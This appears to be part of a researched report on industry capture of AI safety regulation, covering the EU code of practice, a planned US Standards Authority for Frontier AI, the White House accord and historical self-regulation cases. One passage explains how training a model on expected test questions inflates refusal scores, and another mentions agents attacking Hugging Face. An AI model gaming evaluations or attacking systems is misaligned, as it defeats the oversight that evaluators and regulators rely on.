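The companies had a good legal argument against compulsory outside assessment. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions internal or independent external testing. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, claimed that lawmakers had explicitly rejected making outside assessment compulsory during negotiations. The chairs were supposed to explain the law's duties without adding to them, but the final code arguably requires more outside assessment than the Act does.

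Microsoft's practical argument, that the science was immature, also had independent support. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) found that no standards existed for evaluating such models. Rewording a test's questions could substantially change the result, and repeating the same test could give noisy results. But company staff face the same difficulty. Unlike Microsoft, Paskov and colleagues concluded that a group of independent researchers within the Act's institutions should set evaluation standards and keep them up to date.

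The final rule still lets the company choose and pay its evaluator, as British cladding makers chose their laboratories. The code has nothing like Gujarat's random assignment of auditors. The Act partly compensates by letting the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), they concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules. Their main evidence was that the AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups, publishers and small companies had much more limited access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* counts 15 American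 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, on the reported list of invited organisations, nearly half of the total.

Another complaint was that companies could dilute the code by threatening not to sign it, as Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argues. The code was voluntary, and the Commission would have been embarrassed if the main developers had not signed. Meta announced in February 2025, months before there was a final text, that it would not sign.

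Civil society lost most clearly on fundamental rights. The third draft no longer required companies to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that assessing these risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the final code, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, when deciding whether to add to the list.

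The Commission has a legal defence for the workshops. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite model providers and national authorities to help draw up a code, and says that civil society, academics and others may support the process. The Commission could have worked mainly with the companies, but it opened the process to nearly 400 organisations. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise between including civil society and giving companies direct access. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, often criticises the industry, but its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed the openness of the process.

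The chairs defended the process by saying that they wrote the text themselves and took comments from everyone. With the third draft they published explanations for people who had not followed the earlier ones. Bengio and Nuria Oliver, another chair, argued that the code would make developers, most of them non-European, reduce risks that those developers were "uniquely placed to address". The chairs needed to talk to the developers for the same reason, since only the developers knew, for example, how long it takes to prepare a model for outside testers. The chairs had a weaker case for holding separate meetings, because civil society groups could not dispute a company's claim about cost if they had not heard it.

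### Who signed

More than two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the code by the time the duties took effect in August 2025. Microsoft signed although it did not get several changes it had requested, including the removal of harmful manipulation from the list of risks.

Meta still refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which requires outside evaluation. It called the rest of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules overreach. Both companies must still obey the Act. Where they haven't signed, they must show the AI Office that they comply in some other way, and the Commission has warned that such companies may get more requests for information.

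Trade associations disagreed about how much the final text had improved. Bitkom's *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), a statement by the German digital industry's association, called it simpler than the first drafts and closer to the law. Agence Europe reported that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said the text still imposed a disproportionate burden.

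### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not punish breaches. The AI Office said it would work with signatories trying to follow the code and would not treat every early shortfall as a violation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

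No fine or order against a model provider seems to have become public in the first months. The AI Office may still be active, because it can ask for documents privately and a case that ends in a fine would take longer than a few months. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be an obvious early test. OpenAI has signed the safety chapter, which requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office, including serious cyberattacks that involve their models. The law lets the Office ask whether OpenAI's risk assessment had foreseen such an attack and what outside evaluators could see.

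The AI Office's ability to judge the answers is less certain. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions that governments struggle to provide. The Minerals Management Service had the same problem when it regulated offshore drilling.

### Whether the code was captured

A code that served the public would at least have required independent tests of models that might pose new dangers, and the final text does. It is harder to judge whether the code should always have required companies to assess effects on fundamental rights. That would have been defensible, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions those effects, but it would have been difficult to follow for the same reason that JTC 21 is struggling.

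The companies' actions are unusually well recorded for a process of this kind, largely thanks to the German register. They met the chairs separately and lobbied at least one national government, and Meta announced early that it would not sign. The text then changed in two ways that suited the companies. Evaluators lost the "non-restrictive" access they had been promised, and rights became a secondary matter. Some changes went against the companies, including the end of the exemption for in-house expertise, and Microsoft's request to drop manipulation failed.

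The Act explains some of the changes to the code. The chairs had no power to go beyond the Act, and companies with a sound legal argument would have had some effect even in a process that treated everybody equally. The American government was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules, partly for the same reasons as the companies. Companies may plausibly have captured the rights provisions and weakened them, but on external evaluation the evidence points more to ordinary bargaining, with a result that neither side had asked for. Any capture would be weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code demands extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, which get relatively little attention in the Act.

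There is little sign that incumbents shaped the code to keep competitors out. The safety chapter applies to a small number of companies with very large models, and those companies mostly argued for fewer requirements. A records request might reveal more about whether providers weakened the code. If the AI Office published what providers said in their workshops between the second and third drafts, outsiders could compare those requests with the changes the chairs made.

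## The American plan for an industry-run AI standards body

Independent experts appointed by a public authority wrote the European code. In the United States, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body to write safety standards for the most capable AI models, without government oversight. They took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American securities brokers. The original proposal put the body under federal supervision, but that provision was dropped between July and September 2026. Most of what is known about why comes from unnamed sources.

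### A supervised body, as Hassabis proposed it

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026 and explained it in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He proposed that the United States create a standards body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, who release models for anyone to download. Industry would provide most of the money, because testing takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

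The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

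Hassabis wanted the developers to help write the first tests, and the body to write its own secret tests later. Secrecy matters because developers can train a model on the questions they expect. Suppose a test contains 200 dangerous requests and a developer has trained its model on 150 of them. A model that would normally refuse 80 percent might refuse all 150, plus 40 of the other 50, and score 95 percent.

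The proposal is less clear about how voluntary testing would become compulsory. Someone would have to decide that the tests are reliable, and the developers would have an interest in that decision.

### Why the federal version stalled

The White House had already dropped one plan for testing models before release. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order at the last minute. The order would have given the government up to 90 days' access to the most powerful models before their public release. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded the White House to cancel the signing, while OpenAI supported the order. Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, reportedly worried that a voluntary review could later become mandatory.

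Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta denied the story. Musk wrote that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Technology companies had also reportedly pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

Trump signed an order on AI in June, and by July his officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). A draft order that circulated inside the administration in August went further and called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to two people who had seen a draft and were cited in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By the end of the month, the draft had stalled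 too.

A Chinese summary of The Information's later reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), blames opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

The two men are publicly sceptical of new AI rules, but the claim that their scepticism stopped the draft comes from people no outlet has named. Meta disputed a very similar claim in May, so this one calls for some caution. The administration had its own reasons to hesitate. Some officials feared that any new rule would help China catch up, and Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the safety warnings were a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

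### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This is the strongest evidence that the plan exists. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

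As reported, the Authority would have four jobs:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice;
- certify independent auditors.

The standards body's founders had not decided whether it should also test models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but several people in the group reportedly doubted that the center had the resources to keep up.

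The list of possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, the group had discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's centre. Some of these people had not been formally approached, according to 李, although ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar.

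Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models crossed the Authority's thresholds. The membership rules were still undecided.

The Authority was not yet operating in early December. Hassabis had stepped down in August as head of Google's AI work and said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

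### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI) signed a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by its board. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. The White House was considering some, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

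Zuckerberg reportedly suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign.

The accord closely matches Meta's position. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should make sure its own products are safe. The accord asks six companies to do that separately, with no common test and no body that could tell one of them its controls are too weak. If the report about the drafting is right, Meta had opposed a shared regulator and then wrote the agreement that Washington adopted in the meantime.

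The White House met the signatories again on 3 December and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

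These dates make the promises easier to check. But each company still hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there, and the White House statement doesn't say that anyone will publish what the auditors find.

### How much of FINRA the plan includes

Congress gave securities self-regulation its legal basis in 1938, when it let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA was formed in 2007 from one of these associations, the National Association of Securities Dealers, and part of the New York Stock Exchange. It has been the only active association of this kind since then, and it supervises more than 3,000 firms.

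| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal (July) | The Authority (as reported in September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Federal law and registration with the SEC | Federal oversight, form left open | None |
| **Membership** | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary testing, later a condition of selling in the US | Undecided |
| **Who approves the rules** | The SEC, usually after public comment | Not specified | No public authority |
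| **Penalties** | Fines, suspensions, expulsion | Eventually, no access to the US market | None announced |
| **Funding** | Mostly fees from members | Mostly industry | Not announced |

The Authority would certainly have one of these features, because the industry would write its own rules. The industry would probably fund it too, because nobody else has offered to pay. But the Authority would lack the features that give FINRA its power. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, whereas a developer that left the Authority would lose a badge. The nuclear industry's institute also had no legal power to punish anyone, but an insurer and a federal regulator backed it.

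Supervision can also protect a self-regulator from antitrust suits. Courts have sometimes shielded securities self-regulators because the SEC oversees them. As *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* showed, a private standards body without such a supervisor has to defend its conduct under ordinary antitrust law. AI companies are aware of this risk, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked in his September essay for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety.

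A private body that tries to punish its members may also need public supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not make the final decision on who may work in the industry.

FINRA's history shows that supervision doesn't prevent capture. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. At a 25-cent gap, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again would lose $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 at a gap of 12.5 cents. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the dealers' association, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to police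 them and that they had too much influence over it. The SEC made the association give at least half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry.

So a self-regulator with a legal basis, compulsory membership and a public supervisor was still partly captured. It helped that outsiders could see the prices and that the SEC could force a change once it knew. An AI standards body without government oversight would have no equivalent of the SEC, and outsiders can't see the tests a company runs on an unreleased model.

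### The charge that companies would mark their own work

Critics of the plan say developers can't be trusted to judge themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, has objected to industry-run oversight on this ground. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised the idea. In September more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding government oversight to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

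The Authority's most worrying reported job is probably certifying auditors. If the Authority depends on three developers for its budget, and an auditor depends on the Authority for its licence, an auditor that is too strict with one of the three could lose its licence as well as a client. Much of the content of the standards would also come from the companies' own promises. Turning vague promises into precise requirements is useful, but it can't make the companies do anything they haven't offered to do.

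The people chosen to run the Authority will matter. Barnes has spent years testing developers' models from outside the companies. Christiano is a respected safety researcher, but he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would need to stay out of decisions about OpenAI, one of the three founders. His role at the Commerce Department's centre could be a second conflict of interest.

Musk has suggested another safeguard: competing developers would test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and no incentive to be lenient, but they gain by being harsh and by learning how a competitor's model works. The nuclear institute could borrow engineers from other utilities partly because utilities seldom competed for customers. A common fund that assigned auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would avoid both problems, and three companies with this much revenue could easily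 pay for one.

The companies' strongest defense is that they asked for more oversight than they got. The three developers first wanted a body under federal supervision, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has called on the government to set formal standards and create a regulator. If the White House told them to go ahead on their own, it is hard to blame them for the lack of a federal supervisor. But they could still add some of the missing checks themselves. They could give outsiders a majority on the board, and they could publish drafts and answer comments in writing, as accredited American standards bodies must.

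### The charge that the standards would keep out rivals

In October 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and wrote that the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said of the September 2026 plans that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for new regulation while asking for antitrust exemptions, and that this could look like "moat digging". Some people in the industry told The Information that they feared a new barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

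The content of the standards could do more to exclude competitors than testing fees, which would probably not be a barrier. Training a frontier model costs so much that a 30-day review adds little, and Hassabis's proposal exempts developers that don't train one. If the Authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply by switching it off, but a developer whose model 100,000 people had downloaded could not, however carefully it had tested the model. The rule would have a real safety purpose, because nobody can recall a downloaded model, but it would also remove the cheapest competitors of the companies that wrote it.

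The thresholds could also favor some companies over others. If the Authority set them low, small developers would have to go through a process designed for companies a thousand times their size. If it set them just above Meta's best model, Meta would escape rules that bind its rivals.

An agreement to slow down is the hardest case, because it works much the same way whether its purpose is safety or profit. Suppose three developers agree to train one new model every six months instead of every three. Each pays for two training runs a year instead of four, and none of them loses customers to the other two. Any developer outside the agreement can now catch up, so the three would want the rule to cover it too, whether they feared the technology or the competitor.

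Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025. He pointed out that California's SB 53 spared small developers, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The point about SB 53 is good, but the one about customers is weaker, because a start-up that buys Anthropic's model is in a different position from one trying to build a better model. Hassabis's proposal is more relevant because it gives open-source developers seats on the board. It isn't known whether the Authority will do the same.

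The plan's opponents also have money at stake. Meta would have to follow standards written by its rivals. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains models, so a coordinated slowdown or a rule that discouraged new developers could reduce its sales. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that Nvidia also objected when the White House considered banning Chinese open models. These interests matter even if both companies are sincere. Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, but chemical companies' incentives seem to have reduced accidents but not pollution.

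### Private regulators that a government licenses

Some researchers want to keep the industry's expertise without letting the industry supervise itself. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who went on to co-found Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019 and developed the idea in a 2023 paper. A government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that showed they could achieve it, and require every AI company to hire one. The regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper or less intrusive methods. The government would supervise a few regulators instead of many companies, and could take away a regulator's licence.

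Companies could choose the most lenient regulator, as banks once shopped for the credit-rating agency that would give them the best grade. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results, which works for frequent accidents but poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a careful regulator's clients each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a careless regulator's clients a 3 percent chance. With five clients each, the careful regulator has a clean year 95 percent of the time (0.99⁵) and the careless one 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵). The government would usually see two clean records, which wouldn't show which regulator was more careful. To find out, it would need its own experts to examine how the regulators worked.

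Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. A developer that joined a licensed private body and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its model. If the government revoked the body's licence for negligence, all the developers under it would lose this protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency, a reason they lack in Hadfield and Clark's version. But a person harmed by someone misusing a certified model could sue only the user, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

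California has moved in this direction with two measures. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney and backed by the nonprofit Fathom, deals with private bodies that would verify the safety of AI systems under state supervision. The version introduced in 2025 would have given developers certified by such a body a defence against some injury lawsuits, much like Ball's. AB 1405, by assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gives people a way to report auditors who misbehave.

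Both measures leave the technical work to private experts and have a public body decide who is qualified. Under the reported plan for the Authority, companies would decide. The two approaches could conflict, for example if California removed an auditor that the Authority still certified. They could also be combined, if the state recognised the Authority's certificates and reserved the right to stop doing so.

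### What the capture test can say so far

The public would probably benefit from independent tests of the most dangerous models before release, with a public authority that could act on a bad result. Hassabis's July proposal comes fairly close to this, and it is a useful benchmark because one of the companies' own leaders wrote it.

The federal plan moved away from that benchmark. The July proposal included federal oversight, and in August officials were drafting an order. By the end of September the companies had a plan without government oversight, and the White House had an accord that nobody can enforce. If the unnamed sources are right, Meta and Nvidia helped cause this change. That would be capture that weakens regulation, but by companies that wanted no shared regulator rather than by the three that are building one. The dates are well documented, but the companies' influence is not,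 and an administration that disliked AI regulation might have dropped the order without any telephone calls. The May draft leaked, but the August draft has not been published, so outsiders can't check how strict it was.

Entry-barrier capture is harder to assess because the Authority hasn't written a standard yet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit from rules that slowed their rivals, but the public would benefit too if it had good reason to fear those rivals' models. The evidence will come from the first thresholds, how the standards treat downloadable models, and whether anyone outside the three companies can vote. Any capture will matter even more if a government later writes the Authority's standards into law, as OSHA did with the chemical limits of 1968.

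## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table covers every case, including those where industry authorship seems to have worked. The "who checked" column includes anyone who examined the rule or checked whether companies followed it, and the last column gives the result of the capture test.

| Case | Who wrote the rule | Who checked | Who could overrule the authors | Alleged capture | Proof |
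|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boiler code, 1914** | ASME committee | Insurers, state inspectors | States | None | n/a |
| **Boiler cutoffs, 1971** | ASME subcommittee chairman, with a manufacturer | Nobody before the letter went out | ASME's full committee, courts | Entry-barrier | Strong |
| **Plastic conduit, 1980** | NFPA members at an open meeting | Specialist panel | NFPA's board, states | Entry-barrier | Strong on the vote, fair on the harm |
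| **Chemical limits, 1968** | ACGIH volunteers using company data | OSHA, from 1971 | OSHA, one substance at a time | Weakening | Strong for vinyl chloride, weak for the whole list |
| **Beryllium, 1975–2017** | Government hygienists | OSHA | OSHA | Weakening | Fair |
| **Infant sleepers, 2015** | ASTM committee led by a Fisher-Price engineer | Manufacturers | CPSC | Weakening | Fairly strong |
| **Table saws** | Voluntary standards committee | CPSC, from injury data | CPSC | Weakening | Weak on cause |
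| **Nuclear plants** | INPO | INPO, the NRC | NRC | None | n/a |
| **Responsible Care** | Chemical trade association | Companies themselves | Nobody, for the codes | No public rule moved | n/a |
| **Offshore drilling** | API | Companies, if they chose to | MMS | Weakening | Fairly strong for one rule |
| **Grenfell cladding** | Government department | Laboratories and certifiers the makers paid | Government department | Weakening | Strong on deception, weak on capture |
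| **State AI laws** | Legislatures, with companies filling in the content | Companies, state officials | Legislatures | Weakening | Fair |
| **EU AI standards** | Committee with many company experts | European Commission | European Commission | Weakening, by delay | Weak |
| **EU AI code** | 13 appointed experts | Evaluators that companies choose, the AI Office | European Commission | Weakening | Fair on rights, weak on testing |
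| **American AI standards body** | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (planned) | Auditors it certifies (planned) | Nobody so far | Both kinds, by different companies | Too early |

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often industry-written standards fail. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether someone forced companies to release internal documents, as happened in Hydrolevel's lawsuit, the Grenfell inquiry and the House investigation of Fisher-Price. No court or inquiry has done this for the AI rules, so weak evidence there could mean either that companies had little effect or that the evidence hasn't been disclosed.

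### How companies influenced the rules

Committees often started from what companies already sold or did. The sleeper standard allowed the angle of the Rock 'n Play, many chemical limits sat close to the exposures factories had already reached, and API wrote practices that almost every operator could meet. Committees can do this in good faith, since current practice is the one option every member knows to be feasible, but the resulting standard can classify a dangerous practice as safe.

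Companies also held the data. Arconic withheld a failed fire test, and chemical makers had stricter exposure limits inside their own plants than they recommended to ACGIH. Outsiders cannot challenge information given by telephone the way they can challenge a published study.

Many of the people who checked products depended on the companies they were checking, and the newest arrangement at AI developers has a milder form of this problem. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI announced in November that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". One of the four, Apollo Research, said that if an employee who is not on an approved list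 contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The programme still gives outsiders more access than they had before. But an assessor who wants to hear from a worried engineer needs the company's help, which is a problem if the engineer's concerns are about the company.

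Legislators also wrote deference to private standards into law. Congress did this for OSHA and the CPSC, and the EU did it through its presumption of conformity. This deference makes a weak standard hard to replace. Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act relies unusually heavily on standards and codes, even compared with earlier EU product law.

Some organisations that wrote standards also lobbied. API wrote offshore practices while opposing a mandatory version of one of them, and the trade association that certified the Rock 'n Play protested against the limit that would have banned it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all lobby governments, so the body they plan would need some distance from its founders. According to 李, one person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies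 in response to public worry.

### Where industry authorship worked

The boiler code and the nuclear institute are the best examples. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents in its early years, and a beryllium producer eventually helped write a limit ten times stricter than the old one.

In the first three cases, someone closely involved with the standard lost money when safety failed. Hartford paid for boilers that exploded, the nuclear utilities insured one another, and chemical companies bore much of the cost of their own accidents. Public authorities, such as the state boiler inspectors or the NRC, could also step in. The failures they wanted to prevent were easy to see. The cause of a boiler explosion and the party responsible are obvious, unlike those of a cancer that appears 20 years after exposure.

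These conditions occurred together in the successful cases, so we can't tell from those cases which mattered most. The pattern is still a reason to worry about Dean Ball's proposal to protect certified AI developers from some lawsuits, because it would remove part of the financial pressure that seems to have helped elsewhere.

### Three studies of influence on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including one group interview, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees included people in government, universities and civil society, but none then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The researchers showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

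Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem normal, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Examples include presenting regulation as a gift to China and publishing a voluntary safety policy that becomes the model for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Only one interviewee mentioned companies deliberately slowing things down, citing AI standards committees.

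Most of the experts worried about rules that were too weak or didn't exist. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of those three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer described a middle case, in which large companies want the law to require what they already do. This spares them new costs and forces competitors to meet the same standard.

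Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues agree that it would be premature to say it had. They chose their experts partly through referrals, and showing interviewees a list of mechanisms may have prompted some of their answers. The interviews also came before the fights over the California and New York laws and the European code. The interviews are good evidence of what informed outsiders saw companies doing in early 2024, but not evidence that any rule changed as a result.

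*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader idea of capture. Seven experts met weekly for ten months, read earlier research and news reports, and listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to hyping technology and breaking existing laws. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 that researchers had shared in a private forum and 75 Reuters reports from around the time of the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits.

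The study found 249 instances of influence. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public discussion and ways of getting around the law. Nearly half the articles also contained an argument justifying the influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Two people labelled each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is a reasonable method, but the initial disagreement shows how much judgement the labels involve. Some of the mechanisms also fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. For example, a company that ignores a privacy law has broken a rule without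 changing it. Birhane and colleagues say their data can't show whether any of this affected regulation, although they also want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

The sources people cite when American agencies ask for comments on AI are easier to measure, and Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 requests from ten agencies and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, duplicates and mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the citations and tested its accuracy against a sample they had labelled by hand.

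Businesses cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. If Wagner's flooding were common here, they should have sent the most technical material. For a comment of typical length, the researchers' estimates imply about four citations from a business and nine or ten from a university or civil society group. Businesses also relied mostly on websites, while universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

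A citation count leaves out a lot. Tran and colleagues removed reports attached to comments, which is where a company would put material meant to overwhelm an agency, though only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. The "business" category also includes many firms that don't build AI models. A developer's main advantage is information nobody else has, such as how its unreleased model behaves, and there may be nothing to cite for that. Companies can also influence agencies outside written comments, and several of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed described private meetings and dinners. Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether comments changed rules, since many of the requests for comment had not led to rules.

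### What is different about AI

AI has very few leading developers, so Olson's argument suggests that they should organise easily, as 26 nuclear executives did. For now, though, they disagree in public about whether to have a common regulator. Dickinson adds that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI. This is a prediction from theory that the three studies don't test.

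There is also no agreed measure of a safe model. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 goals, including preventing harm, innovation and legal certainty. Testing for capture starts with deciding what rule would have served the public, so disagreement about goals makes capture easy to allege but hard to prove. The speed of AI development makes this worse, because developers can release several generations of models in the five years ANSI gives a standards body to review a standard, and somebody has to keep rewriting the tests.

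Governments have little expertise of their own, at least in the United States. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In 2010, INPO spent ten times that $10 million on the nuclear industry alone. The US centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its test reports. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

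AI companies are also asking for rules. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's July proposal within a day, and that Amodei wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Commerce Department's centre more money and support. Industries have asked for rules before, and boiler makers had good reasons to want a single code. But Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many AI companies support regulation in public but much less in private. A request for rules is therefore weak evidence of either good faith or capture. Comparing the rule a company asks for with the one it later accepts is more useful.

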